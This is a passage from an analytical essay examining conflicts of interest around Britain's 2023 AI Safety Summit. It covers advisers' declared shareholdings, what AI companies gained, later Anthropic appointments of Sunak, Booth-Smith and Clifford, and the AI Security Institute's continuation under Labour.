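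Clifford's arrangements look looser. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), lists dozens of shareholdings but none in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Under its conditions for his job as the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser, which began in January 2025, he could make no new investments in AI companies, and had to keep out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he finished the job. The register gives no conditions for his three months as envoy. He may have had unpublished ones, and The Citizens reported that he took a sabbatical from his company. But an envoy could learn things about government plans useful to an AI investor, and by 2025 officials evidently thought that risk called for detailed rules.

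The two registers also show connections that the campaigners had not reported. Clifford had invested in a Plural fund and held shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. He also declared that a relative was a researcher at GovAI, which had held a workshop on the summit's aims, and that the relative had been on secondment to the department. The register gives no dates for the secondment.

The most awkward case is Faculty, a British AI company that was one of the Taskforce's partners by the end of October 2023. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty, which he sold even though the department considered the company outside the Taskforce's scope. Clifford agreed to sell his shares only when he took the 2025 job, so he probably still owned them while he was vice-chair of the advisory board. Neither register contains evidence that either man chose Faculty as a partner or made money from the arrangement.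 But as a partner, Faculty was clearly relevant to the Taskforce's work, whatever the Taskforce's formal scope.

### What the companies gained

Personal ties give companies an opportunity to influence policy. Judging whether they used it for their own benefit requires looking at what they got.

At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing after the summit, the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher worried that safety rules could be so expensive that only big developers would survive. Clifford called this "a huge risk" and replied that testing the largest models spares small firms. He accepted that some criticisms of the government's relationship with the big developers were reasonable, but rejected the charge of "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

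Clifford was defending his own work, but the evidence supports him on this point. The Citizens had accused the big companies of "pulling up the drawbridge". To shut out competitors at Bletchley, the companies would have needed something like a licence for training large models or a limit on open release. They got neither, and Sunak invited Mistral, a newer company that competed with the leaders partly by giving its models away.

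Companies can also benefit when a government decides not to regulate them at all, and this version of the suspicion fits the outcome better. The companies kept their model weights and made promises that no court could enforce. However, ministers had chosen in March to rely on existing regulators, eight weeks before the three chief executives came to Downing Street. The companies did not need to persuade the government to adopt this policy, although their willingness to cooperate made it easier to keep.

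The AI companies influenced the summit's subject more than any other part of it. Sunak traces his decision to the visit of 24 May, and the companies stood to gain if talk of future catastrophe crowded out complaints about present harms. But they could persuade him without controlling him. A prime minister should listen when the people building a technology tell him it may be dangerous, and then find out whether they are right. Sunak set aside £100 million for a team that could do so, which is hard to explain if the industry controlled him. The companies' main advantage was that this team needed their permission to test unreleased models, so they kept a say in how closely the government examined them.

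### Three jobs at Anthropic

After the summit, the Institute for Government suggested that Sunak had one eye on his legacy and "perhaps another on his future", since some people thought he might look for a job in Silicon Valley. Two years later he became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted such jobs, set out its findings in a letter to him, *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

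The committee called Sunak "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". It did not think anyone could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward for his decisions in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and he had held no one-to-one meetings with the company. He told the committee that Anthropic approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee noted that he had introduced policies that could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic, "directly or indirectly".

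It approved the job with conditions and stressed that its advice was not an endorsement. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He had to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and he could never use privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife, so money is unlikely to have been his motive for taking this job.

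The committee's finding is limited because it relied on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it, and because the committee was assessing a job, not investigating why he had held a summit. Its letter also treated Bletchley as one of several large events where he "may have come across" Anthropic, but he had chaired a small session there at which Anthropic and eight other developers discussed testing with governments. He dealt with Anthropic more closely than the letter implies, though the session concerned the whole industry.

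Sunak told the committee that the job followed from his background in finance and technology and his understanding of world affairs, not from his time in office. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could have hired many former financiers but very few former prime ministers. Although the appointment shows that Anthropic valued his experience in 2025, it does not show that he had such a job in mind in 2023.

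His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined the company a few months earlier. He told the committee that he had attended the 24 May meeting as an observer, said nothing and had no other contact with Anthropic while in government (Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025)). He got the job by answering an advertisement. The committee saw a "limited" risk that the job would look like a reward, but barred him from dealing with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left Downing Street.

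Clifford's move in September 2026 caused the most trouble. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, told ministers this was "a clear conflict of interest" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

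Two days before her letter, Anthropic had already responded to such concerns by saying that Clifford would take no part in any matter involving the company and that ARIA's executives decided its programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). ARIA said the business department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards. Within days Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA so that his new job did not become "a distraction" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Ministers asked him to stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor.

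The dispute was about ARIA and is not evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic at Bletchley. Even so, three of the people closest to the 2023 policy later went to work for Anthropic. The company may have wanted people who understood governments, and people worried about AI may have wanted to work for a company that talks a lot about safety. Nobody has produced evidence of a promise made in 2023. The wider problem remains even if all three behaved perfectly, because officials who negotiate with AI companies now know that those companies may later employ them.

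### The institute after Sunak

Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute, which suggests it was more than Sunak's legacy project. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Onwurah that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Burnham's government gave the institute another £120 million in October 2026, which is more than the Taskforce's initial budget.

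Labour also brought back de Zoete, the adviser who had led Sunak's work on the summit. In March 2026 it gave him a part-time civil service job (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). In August he became director of the institute (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). By then the government had abolished DSIT, the department that had organised the summit.

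Labour ministers had no interest in protecting Sunak's reputation, and de Zoete had been a prominent Conservative adviser and Vote Leave campaigner. The ministers' decisions are therefore good evidence that the institute was useful to a government regardless of who got the credit.

They are much weaker evidence against industry influence, since companies lobby every government. In the same October package, HM Treasury announced a laboratory to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. It also argued that spending on security gives investors the confidence to build in Britain, much as Sunak's team had. De Zoete's job in March was partly to attract investment, and he described himself as an investor in over a hundred start-ups. Trendall reports that the department did not say whether it had advertised the post, only that it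 had followed the recruitment rules. Two parties have now found the same small circle of people useful, perhaps because so few people in Britain know both government and the AI industry.

### Why motives do not settle the question

Whether the summit was good policy depends on whether the risks justified it, whether it helped to reduce them, and whether the government could have done more with the same money and attention. The answers do not depend on Sunak's ambitions. A prime minister with the purest motives could have set up a useless institute, and when the institute finds that a model can help a hacker, the finding is right or wrong whatever Sunak hoped to gain by founding it.

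Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the result. The public has to trust the institute when it keeps its findings secret, and MPs had to trust Clifford when he told them that testers did not need full model weights. A financial tie, or the prospect of a job, is then a good reason to demand more evidence. Motives also help to predict what a government will do when its aims conflict. In 2023 ministers wanted both to scrutinise the companies and to stay on good terms with them, and they put good relations first when they had to choose over model weights.

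More documents could narrow the dispute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked ministers to publish their assessment of Clifford's two roles and the advice behind it (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)). The equivalent papers from 2023 would be more relevant to the summit.

| Document | Question it could help answer |
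|---|---|
| Notes of the 24 May meeting and officials' briefing for it | Who raised extreme risks, and did the companies ask for anything? |
| Advice to Sunak between 24 May and 7 June | Did his aides recommend a summit for safety, publicity or investment? |
| Correspondence with companies about access and investment | Did the government trade one for the other? |
| Interests declared in 2023 by Clifford, de Zoete and the Taskforce's advisers | Which conflicts did officials know about, and how did they handle them? |
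| Records of how the Taskforce chose its partners | Did anyone with shares in Faculty take part in choosing it? |

The British government normally keeps such papers closed for about 20 years, but can release some earlier under freedom of information law. The advice to Sunak would be the most revealing, because his aides wrote it before anyone knew how the summit would turn out. He and Clifford have explained their motives mostly in hindsight, and both later went to work for one of the companies involved.
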